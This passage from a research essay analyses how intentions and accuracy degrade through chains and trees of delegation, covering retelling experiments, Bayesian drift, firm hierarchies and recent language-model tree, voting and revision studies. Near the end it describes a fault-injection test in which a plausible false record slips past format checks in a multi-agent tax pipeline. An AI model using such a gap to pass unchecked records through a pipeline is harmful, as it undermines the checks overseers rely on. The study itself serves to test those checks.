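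A person recalling a list for the third time still remembers studying it, and can use that memory to correct or add to the previous attempt. A copy far down a tree never saw the root's question and has only the message from its parent. Repeated recall is therefore more like a tree in which every node can look up the original. Recall could stay constant because of this access rather than because the same person is recalling each time, so the result doesn't show that a chain of copies would lose nothing.

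Separating the two would take an experiment in which people reproduce their own earlier version after completely forgetting the original. The result for "sleep" suggests what might happen. People supply the missing word because of associations they share with most other English speakers, and copies would share even more of them.

### Chains of identical reasoners

Mathematical results suggest that copies with perfect goals would still lose the root's message. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish (2007), and later Jing Xu and Griffiths (2010), showed that chains of identical reasoners drift towards the beliefs they all started with. *How memory biases affect information transmission* applies a similar analysis to Bartlett's chains.

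The simplest version uses a single number. Suppose each copy receives a somewhat unreliable message about the period over which to compare costs. Before reading it, the copy believes that such periods are usually about μ, give or take σ₀. Messages have a typical error of σ. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate after receiving a message x is

λx + (1 − λ)μ, where λ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²).

If the copy passes this estimate on and the next copy treats it in the same way, the average message after d handoffs is

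μ + λ^d·(x₀ − μ),

where x₀ is what the root said. This is Williamson's formula again, with λ as the fidelity. The difference is that the lost part of the message doesn't disappear. The copies' own assumption takes its place.

For example, suppose the root says thirty years, the copies expect about ten, σ₀ is 10 and σ is 5, so λ is 0.8.

| Handoffs | Average message, in years | Share of the root's correction that remains |
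|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100% |
| 1 | 26 | 80% |
| 3 | 20 | 51% |
| 5 | 17 | 33% |
| 10 | 12 | 11% |

Each copy in this chain responds sensibly to an unreliable message by giving some weight to what it already believed. After enough handoffs, the message mostly reflects the copies' assumptions and retains almost nothing of what the root wanted, even though no copy was careless or selfish. Two chains of different people might drift to different numbers and reveal the problem, but two chains of copies would both end up near ten.

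Experiments with people show the same pattern. In one, groups learned to classify fish that varied in size. Each person then saw pictures of fish very briefly and reproduced their sizes from memory, and these reproductions became the next person's pictures. From person to person, the sizes converged on what the group had learned to expect. The experimenters had chosen these expectations, so the drift is hard to attribute to anything else.

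The drift also affects how to interpret a chain that levels off. Bartlett thought that a story eventually reaches a relatively fixed form, and this form would keep some overlap with the original. That overlap may be only the part of the original that the last person would have guessed anyway. If the root had wanted a ten-year comparison all along, the chain above would have delivered it almost perfectly, but the root would not have influenced the result.

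All of this depends on messages being unreliable. If σ is 0, then λ is 1 and nothing drifts, so a question that every node copies word for word is safe. The risk comes from what the nodes rephrase, summarise or leave unstated.

### Strangers continuing one another's work

Retelling only passes information on, whereas a node in a question-answering tree has to make progress on a problem. Ought ran experiments closer to a node's task, in which programmers each worked on a problem for a few minutes and then left it, with notes, to someone who had not seen it before. They had to make progress without anyone understanding the whole problem for long, as factored cognition requires.

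In a relay, unlike a retelling chain, the unfinished program passes on unchanged. The reasoning behind it can get lost, such as why the last programmer chose one method and what they had already tried. Reading also takes time. Suppose six people have ten minutes each, and everyone after the first needs four minutes to understand the notes. Together they have 40 minutes of useful time, compared with 60 for one person working for an hour. Suppose also that each newcomer has a one-in-five chance of misunderstanding the plan and starting again. The first plan then has only a 33 per cent chance of lasting through all five handoffs.

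These two losses call for different remedies. Longer turns would fix the lost time, and with an hour each, the four minutes would hardly matter. Better notes would help with the abandoned plans, but they take longer to write and read. So if a relay does worse than one person with the same total time, that alone doesn't show whether the problem is impossible to divide or whether the turns were simply too short. A sceptic about HCH can reasonably take such a failure as a warning, and a defender can reasonably answer that nobody proposes to give each copy only a few minutes. (Ought's own thought experiment used 15, so the answer is weaker against that version.)

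Varying the length of the turns would help settle this. If relays catch up with individuals as turns get longer, attention was the main problem. If they remain behind, the problem is more likely to be in the messages or the division of the work. Even then, the programmers have different skills, and a relay can stall because the one person who knew the right technique had the problem at the wrong time. That wouldn't happen in a tree of copies, where either all the copies would know the technique or none would.

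A relay is also a chain rather than a tree. Each programmer chooses what to do next after seeing the work so far, while the root of a tree must divide the question before any answers come back. Success in a relay would therefore be weak evidence that people can divide problems in advance.

Ought also tested whether people can judge an argument one step at a time, with each judge seeing only a small part. This concerns checking more than delegation. An argument can be wrong even if every step looks right. Suppose one step shows that design B has the lower total cost over ten years, and another shows that the city should choose the design with the lower total cost over its lifetime. "Total cost" covers ten years in the first step and the design's lifetime in the second, and a judge who sees only one of the steps cannot notice the change. Someone has to look at the two together, and the number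 of pairs grows much faster than the number of steps. Ten steps make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

### Large firms

Firms are the only human hierarchies that are numerous and keep accounts. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (2002) used the 784 largest US manufacturing firms in 1998, all with revenues above $500 million, to test an account of the limits to growth that Williamson developed after his 1967 model. Williamson gave four reasons why large firms suffer. Employees feel little connection to the firm's purpose, senior managers become insulated and look after themselves, large firms find it hard to reward good work, and information is distorted as it passes between layers. The first three are mostly about motives, and only the last is the control loss of the 1967 model.

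None of these can be observed directly, so Canbäck used structural equation modelling, which estimates hidden variables from several indirect measures along with their effects on one another. He found that the four problems together hold firms back, reducing growth more than profitability. *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, by Canbäck, Samouel and Price, uses the same sample and appears to report an estimated weight of −0.62 on growth. If so, a firm one standard deviation worse on the combined measure of bureaucratic problems would grow 0.62 standard deviations more slowly, if everything else in the model stayed the same.

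The two accounts disagree about whether distorted communication harms performance. The thesis describes the evidence as inconclusive, while the paper counts the hypothesis as confirmed, with a probability below 0.1 per cent that chance alone would produce the result. The paper's diagram suggests that this claim may be less impressive than it sounds, because the four problems are all linked to one combined variable, and only that variable affects growth and profit. The significance levels for the four hypotheses match those of the links between the problems and the combined variable. The paper therefore seems to show that firms with distorted communication tend to have the other problems too, and that firms with this collection of problems grow more slowly.

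The combined variable also reflects managers' insulation much more than distorted communication, accounting for about 86 per cent of the variation in insulation but only about 16 per cent of the variation in distorted communication. The model's measures include the age of the company and how long its leaders have held their posts. Old companies with long-serving leaders may grow slowly for many reasons, such as markets that have stopped growing. The data cover a single year, so they can't show whether bureaucracy slowed the firms down or whether slow growth made them bureaucratic.

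Better measurements wouldn't entirely solve this. If fidelity at each handoff is g·m·a·k, for shared goals, understood messages, attention and skill, then control at the bottom after d handoffs satisfies

ln A = d·(ln g + ln m + ln a + ln k).

Comparing firms of different depths can at best reveal the sum in brackets. More data on depth and performance would not separate the loss caused by conflicting goals from the loss caused by lost messages.

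To separate the two, something has to change g without changing m, or m without changing g. Removing a layer of management changes d and leaves much of the firm the same, but not everything. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, studied more than 300 large American firms and found that many had become flatter since the mid-1980s, with more managers reporting directly to the chief executive and fewer levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions. Flatter firms also tended to rely more on long-term rewards such as stock options, so motives changed along with depth, and the chief executive's attention was spread over more people.

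If a firm removes a layer and changes its pay scheme at the same time, nobody can tell from its results how much of any improvement came from removing the layer. For example, a firm with six handoffs and α = 0.9 has 53 per cent control at the bottom. Removing one layer raises this to 59 per cent, but so does keeping all the layers and introducing a pay scheme that raises α from 0.90 to 0.916.

Small teams with a common purpose, like the group house that put a price on covid risks, better show the loss that remains when motives hardly matter. In another such team, people sometimes name a price when a colleague asks them to stay late for a meeting. The price is occasionally much higher than the colleague expected, because only the person asked knew how much trouble staying would be. But these are anecdotes about a few people, and they don't give a rate of loss.

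Firms also provide little evidence about very deep trees. According to Canbäck, no business in the United States had more than ten levels, or nine handoffs, at the time of his study. The largest, Wal-Mart, had 910,000 employees, and a firm of that size with ten levels needs an average span of only four to five. A tree with a hundred handoffs is more than ten times as deep as any firm he could have observed. If α were 0.99, a hundred handoffs would lose 63 per cent of the original intention, but nine would lose less than 9 per cent, which a researcher could easily miss among the other differences between firms.

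## Experiments with language-model trees

Between late 2025 and September 2026, researchers published experiments that varied the depth of language-model trees and chains, the number of workers or votes, and what a checker could do. Most use tasks with a known right answer, so they reveal more about node error than about fidelity.

### One layer against two

Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with a recursive language model, which writes its own code for splitting a long text and passes the pieces to copies of itself. By default the copies can't make calls of their own, so the tree has a depth of 1. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026), Wang allowed a second layer.

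Wang tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In a search task, the model had to find one item hidden in a long text. In a counting task, it had to classify nearly every entry in a text of up to 65,536 tokens and then count or compare the categories.

| Model and task | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, search | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, search | 100% | 90% | 90% |
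| DeepSeek v3.2, counting | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, counting | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

The second layer never improved a score, but each score comes from a single run of 20 questions, so DeepSeek's fall from 85 to 70 per cent means 14 right answers instead of 17. If the two depths were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance almost half the time. A gap as large as DeepSeek's fall from 100 to 70 per cent on the search task would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so recursion probably did hurt it there.

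DeepSeek's jump from 0 to 42 per cent on the counting task is misleading. Wang found that the model without recursion had worked out the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the format the scoring required. Formatting also caused some of the losses in the recursive runs, where Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of code that would have printed its answer instead of the answer itself. A better interface would presumably fix this without changing the depth.

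Another failure resembles the cost node's failure in the transit example. One search question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text. At depth 2, DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. That is a sensible answer from someone who has the question but not the text. Wang doesn't trace which call lost the text, but even a very capable copy could easily make this mistake if it never received the text.

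The second layer was also slow. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to answer a search question directly, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. It used slightly fewer tokens at depth 2 than at depth 1, so the extra time wasn't spent reading or writing more text. In Wang's logs, models made one call after another to verify answers they already had.

### Depth and the amount of work

Deeper trees usually also do more work, so it is hard to tell whether the depth or the amount of work causes the errors. Zhiyuan He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, separated the two using nested logic expressions. The expression (1 AND 0) OR 1 has two operations and a depth of 2, because the OR needs the result of the AND. An expression with many operations can still be shallow if most of them don't depend on one another.

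The models were small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 architecture, trained only on this kind of problem. One model learned from expressions with at most five operations and then had to evaluate larger ones in a single step. At depth 5, it got 57 per cent right with seven operations and 68 per cent right with fourteen, so doubling the number of operations did not reduce accuracy. With ten operations, accuracy fell from 80 per cent at depth 4 to 51 per cent at depth 7, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

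Zhiyuan He argues that each layer of the network can resolve only one level of nesting. But models with eight layers did no better than models with four, so the depth of the training examples may have mattered more than the number of layers.

A second system worked in rounds. One model found the innermost operations, another solved them and copied out the rest, and the next round started from the shorter expression. After training on depths of up to five, this system got 66.7 per cent of true-or-false expressions right at depth 12, compared with 51.8 per cent for the single-step model. Repetition alone was not enough, since accuracy fell to zero by depth 8 in a loop without the separate step of finding the solvable parts.

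The accuracy of the two-model system fell more slowly than a strong exponential would, which Zhiyuan He thinks may reflect correlated errors between rounds. The true-or-false task allows another explanation. If each round keeps a fraction α of the system's edge over guessing, its accuracy after d rounds is

(1 + α^d)/2.

An α of 0.913 gives 66.7 per cent after twelve rounds. The curve levels off towards 50 per cent even though α never changes, because a second error can cancel the first. Some errors also disappear on the way up the tree. For example, 0 AND x is 0 whatever x is, so a mistake about x doesn't change the result. Cancellation can't explain the similar pattern in the arithmetic task, where there are a thousand possible answers and two errors rarely cancel.

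### The same work with more workers

An experimenter can also keep the task the same and split it among more nodes. Santos (August 2026) did this in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, using value-added tax on sales within and between countries. Each case needs five decisions: what kind of product it is, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether the product is exempt, and whether the supplier or the customer must account for the tax. The correct answers came from a program that applies a fixed set of rules.

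Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from 2025, made the decisions in every configuration. The configurations differed only in the number of workers, with the same tools, checks and order of decisions. Santos ran 40 cases five times with each configuration, for 200 runs per row. The last three columns show the earliest decision that went wrong in each failed run.

| Workers | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Country wrong | Rate wrong | Who pays wrong |
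|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 11,317 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 83% | 14,590 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 83% | 13,591 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 77% | 15,845 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

A single worker often chose the wrong country, but workers with fewer decisions to make rarely did. With five workers, most errors instead occurred in the last decision, where one worker had to combine four records that it hadn't produced. The effect was strongest for sales between businesses in different countries. Three workers got 92 per cent of these right and five got only 62 per cent, although there were just ten such cases.

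One would expect this pattern if smaller questions are easier and each handoff loses something, but the evidence for it is weak. Two workers beat one by 11 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 21, and the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither two nor three workers clearly beat five. Santos estimates that confirming effects of this size would take about 90 cases.

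The extra tokens may also have helped. A single agent without the program that coordinates the workers got 75.5 per cent right, and 76.5 per cent with a longer prompt that brought its token use closer to that of two workers. This suggests that the division of work mattered more than the tokens, but the remaining gap of 6.5 points could be due to chance.

### Errors at each handoff

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy along chains of two or three agents that wrote about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything earlier agents had written, then wrote a new version. The researchers split each version into individual claims and compared them with reference facts. They published results from 500 chains in June 2026.

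In the chains of three, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, where lower is better. The score isn't the share of false claims, since the first drafts had a factual accuracy of 78.9 per cent. But factual accuracy also fell, to 76.9 per cent. Of the claims tracked between versions, agents corrected or weakened 54.6 per cent, made 7.3 per cent worse, and deleted or overcorrected 15.2 per cent. Part of the improvement in the hallucination score therefore came from saying less.

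Most of the fall in the hallucination score may come from the order of the models rather than from depth. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. For example, LLaMA's average score over the whole experiment exactly equals the final score of the three-agent chains. If LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims, the score would fall at the third position even if handoffs had no effect.

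A baseline in which one model revised its own answer avoids this problem. Revision lowered the hallucination score from 0.418 for a single answer to 0.371, a reduction about a third as large as the mixed chain's apparent improvement. Factual accuracy again fell slightly, from 79.2 to 78.1 per cent.

The message is also much easier to preserve in these chains than in Bartlett's, because every agent can reread the original prompt. A retelling chain, in which each copy sees only the previous version, would be a harder test. The comparison of people with ChatGPT mentioned earlier found that people add more novelty when they retell a story. Models may therefore distort stories less by inventing things, but this finding doesn't show how many details they drop.

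### Is the loss at each layer constant?

In Williamson's basic formula, α is the same at every layer. The table shows the fraction of the previous score that remained after each step in these experiments. For the logic task, the fractions are calculated from how far the scores exceeded what guessing would give.

| Experiment | Fraction kept at successive steps |
|---|---|
| Wang, DeepSeek, search | 0.85, then 0.82 |
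| Wang, Kimi K2, search | 0.90, then 1.00 |
| Wang, DeepSeek, counting | 0.80 (depth 1 to depth 2) |
| Wang, Kimi K2, counting | 0.69, then 0.92 |
| Zhiyuan He, true-or-false logic | 0.91 on average over twelve rounds |
| Jamshidi and colleagues, factual accuracy | 0.99, then about 0.98 |
| Santos, one to two, two to three and three to five workers | 1.15, 1.00, then 0.93 |

These figures don't support a constant α. DeepSeek's results on the search task come closest, but two steps and 20 questions are too few to establish a law. In the tax study, the first split raised accuracy, whereas any α below 1 would have lowered it. Two opposing effects describe that study better: a gain from smaller questions and a loss from combining the answers.

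The differences between rows also affect predictions for deep trees. If α were 0.84, as DeepSeek's search results suggest, ten layers would keep 17 per cent of the original accuracy, compared with 88 per cent at the average rate in the chains of three agents. A value measured on one task is therefore of little use for predicting the value on another. All of these values also combine node error with any failure to understand the request.

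Newer models would probably lose less in answering questions and combining answers. The most recent models in these experiments are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none was released in the second half of 2026. But fewer errors don't necessarily make deeper trees worthwhile. In the earlier example with a span of 5 and γ = 2, the best tree had a depth of 2 and raised accuracy from 10 to 86 per cent. If a better model cuts both the loss from answering and the loss from combining to a tenth, the best depth is still 2. The direct answer is then right 79 per cent of the time and the tree 98.5 per cent, so the tree adds 19 percentage points instead of 76.

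The best depth falls if models improve faster at answering directly than at combining answers. Kimi K2 may already be an example, since it got 86.6 per cent on the counting task by reading the text itself. With the same span and γ, even one split would lower that score if the combining step went wrong more than about 11 per cent of the time. Better models would justify deeper trees mainly on questions still too hard for them to answer directly.

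### Voting on every step

The most striking demonstration of redundancy is the solving of the million-step puzzle that Anchan and Sen mention, the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed it without a mistake using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

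Each call to the model made only one move. The model received a written strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new position. The next call started from that position, so the calls formed a chain of over a million handoffs rather than a branching tree.

For every move, the system collected at least three answers and continued until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

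p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance that the whole solution is right.

| Lead required, k | 1% error per answer | 0.1% error per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | almost 100% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong result about a thousand times less likely, so a task with a billion steps needs a lead of four instead of three. The total computation grows slightly faster than the length of the task. It is far less than tripling every question in a branching tree would require, because the voters all share the same agreed position at each step.

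The method depends on very small steps. If one call had to make a hundred moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if they agreed on all hundred. With a 1 per cent error rate per move, the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues imply that making a hundred moves per call would roughly double the expected cost, and making a thousand would multiply it by about 17,000.

Before counting votes, the system also rejected any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers often meant that the model had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so they hardly affected the average error rate, but they tended to occur on the same moves, where wrong answers could have won the vote.

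Open questions lack most of the conditions that made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no call had to work out how to divide the problem. Each move had one right answer in a fixed format, so a simple program could count identical votes. The positions of the disks were all the information the next call needed. The researchers also knew the right moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose k before the full run.

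Above all, the right move was almost always the model's most common answer. For a question like "Compare the total cost", the most common answer may not be the intended one. If 70 per cent of a model's runs assume ten years and 30 per cent assume the intended thirty, voting until one answer leads by three selects thirty years only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a single run.

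### How often copies make the same mistake

Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors by giving GPT-4.1-mini the same 10,000 moves twice. No move was wrong in both runs. This is limited evidence that the errors were independent, because there were so few of them. If each run had ten errors and the correlation ρ between the runs' errors was 0.2, the runs would share two errors on average, but would share none about 14 per cent of the time.

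The full solution is better evidence, because if the model had preferred a wrong move at even one step in 350,000, the vote would probably have failed somewhere in the million moves. But the errors weren't completely independent. If they had been, the first two answers would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. They were both wrong on many more when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. One move needed 18 rounds of voting.

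The tax study suggests a far higher correlation on a less uniform task. Santos doesn't report the correlation, but it can be estimated roughly from the published intervals. If failures had been independent across the 200 runs with one worker, the 95 per cent interval around the accuracy of 72 per cent would extend about 6 points either way. The study's interval, which allows for repeated runs of the same case, extends about 9 points. With five runs per case, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance by 1 + 4ρ, so ρ is about 0.3. The other configurations give values between about 0.3 and 0.4.

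With a correlation of 0.3, averaging the results of even a very large number of runs is only about as good as averaging three independent ones. The correlation's effect on a majority vote depends on how difficulty varies between cases. If difficulty varies smoothly, following a beta distribution, most runs would get about 15 per cent of cases wrong. A majority vote over an unlimited number of five-worker runs would then raise accuracy from 77 to about 85 per cent, leaving about two thirds of the original error.

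Both results come from copies of one model, so ρ depends on the task as well as on the copies. The moves in the puzzle are all about equally easy, and errors are mostly random. Tax cases differ in difficulty, and the same model fails repeatedly on a hard one.

Using different models instead of copies may not help much. The estimate for copies, two thirds, is within the range of 21 to 90 per cent that the earlier paper on committees of AI agents gives for open models from different families. But the tasks differ, so a fair comparison would give the same questions to several copies of one model and to several different models.

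### Sending work back

In the mathematics of checking, a rejected answer leads to a new attempt that is as likely to be right as the first. A language model may instead change its existing answer to satisfy the critic. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, September 2026) tested what happens when a manager can demand revisions.

Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. A researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic worked in turn under a manager. In one version of the team, the manager could send work back up to twice. In the other, it could only comment, and the run ended after the critic had read the draft. The experimenters assigned five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the roles at random, so the teams mixed different models rather than using copies of one.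 Both reports on each laptop used the same assignment.

The five models also rated the reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Teams whose manager could not demand revisions scored 4.72 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 for teams whose manager could, and they scored higher for clarity too. The differences are small, but a difference in usefulness this large would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Teams whose manager could demand revisions also used 51.5 per cent more tokens in total.

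The loss seems to come from the revisions. Before any revision, the researchers' measures of the text showed no detectable difference between drafts from the two kinds of team. The final reports were about the same length, but those from teams with a powerful manager contained 53 per cent more words such as "may" and "could". Each revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. Managers chose when to ask for a revision, so some of that association may be because the reports they sent back were already harder to write.

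More cautious wording isn't always worse, since "may" could be the more accurate word when the evidence about a laptop is thin. A panel of language models might prefer confident prose anyway. A program checked the specifications against the product listing and found nearly the same accuracy in both versions (4.52 and 4.54). Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when a manager can verify the work. Their results are consistent with this but don't show it, because accuracy was already high and revision didn't raise it.

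Starting again may work better than revising. In another part of the tax study, Santos forced the worker responsible for one decision to time out, which made it start again. With a single worker, which had to redo the whole case, accuracy rose from 72 to 88 per cent and token use nearly tripled. There was no such gain with two, three or five workers. Santos suggests that the checks selected the better of several attempts. But every run without a timeout also ended with an answer that passed the checks, so it isn't clear why the new attempts were so much better.

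The same study shows that a check on form can do little. After a worker had finished one of the five decisions, Santos replaced its record with a false one that had the right format and cited a real but irrelevant rule. Later workers and checks could still catch the mistake.

| Workers | Accuracy normally | Accuracy with one false record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 83% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 34.5% |
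| 5 | 77% | 31% |

About nine in ten of these runs still produced an answer that passed every check, and most of those answers were wrong. The system replaced the false record in about 78 per cent of runs, but often another worker had already used it or the replacement was also wrong. Dividing the work did more damage here than in normal runs, since a worker who receives a validated record has little reason to question it. The checks compared each record with the required format and the rule it cited, but someone would have had to go back to the original sale to catch the false ones.
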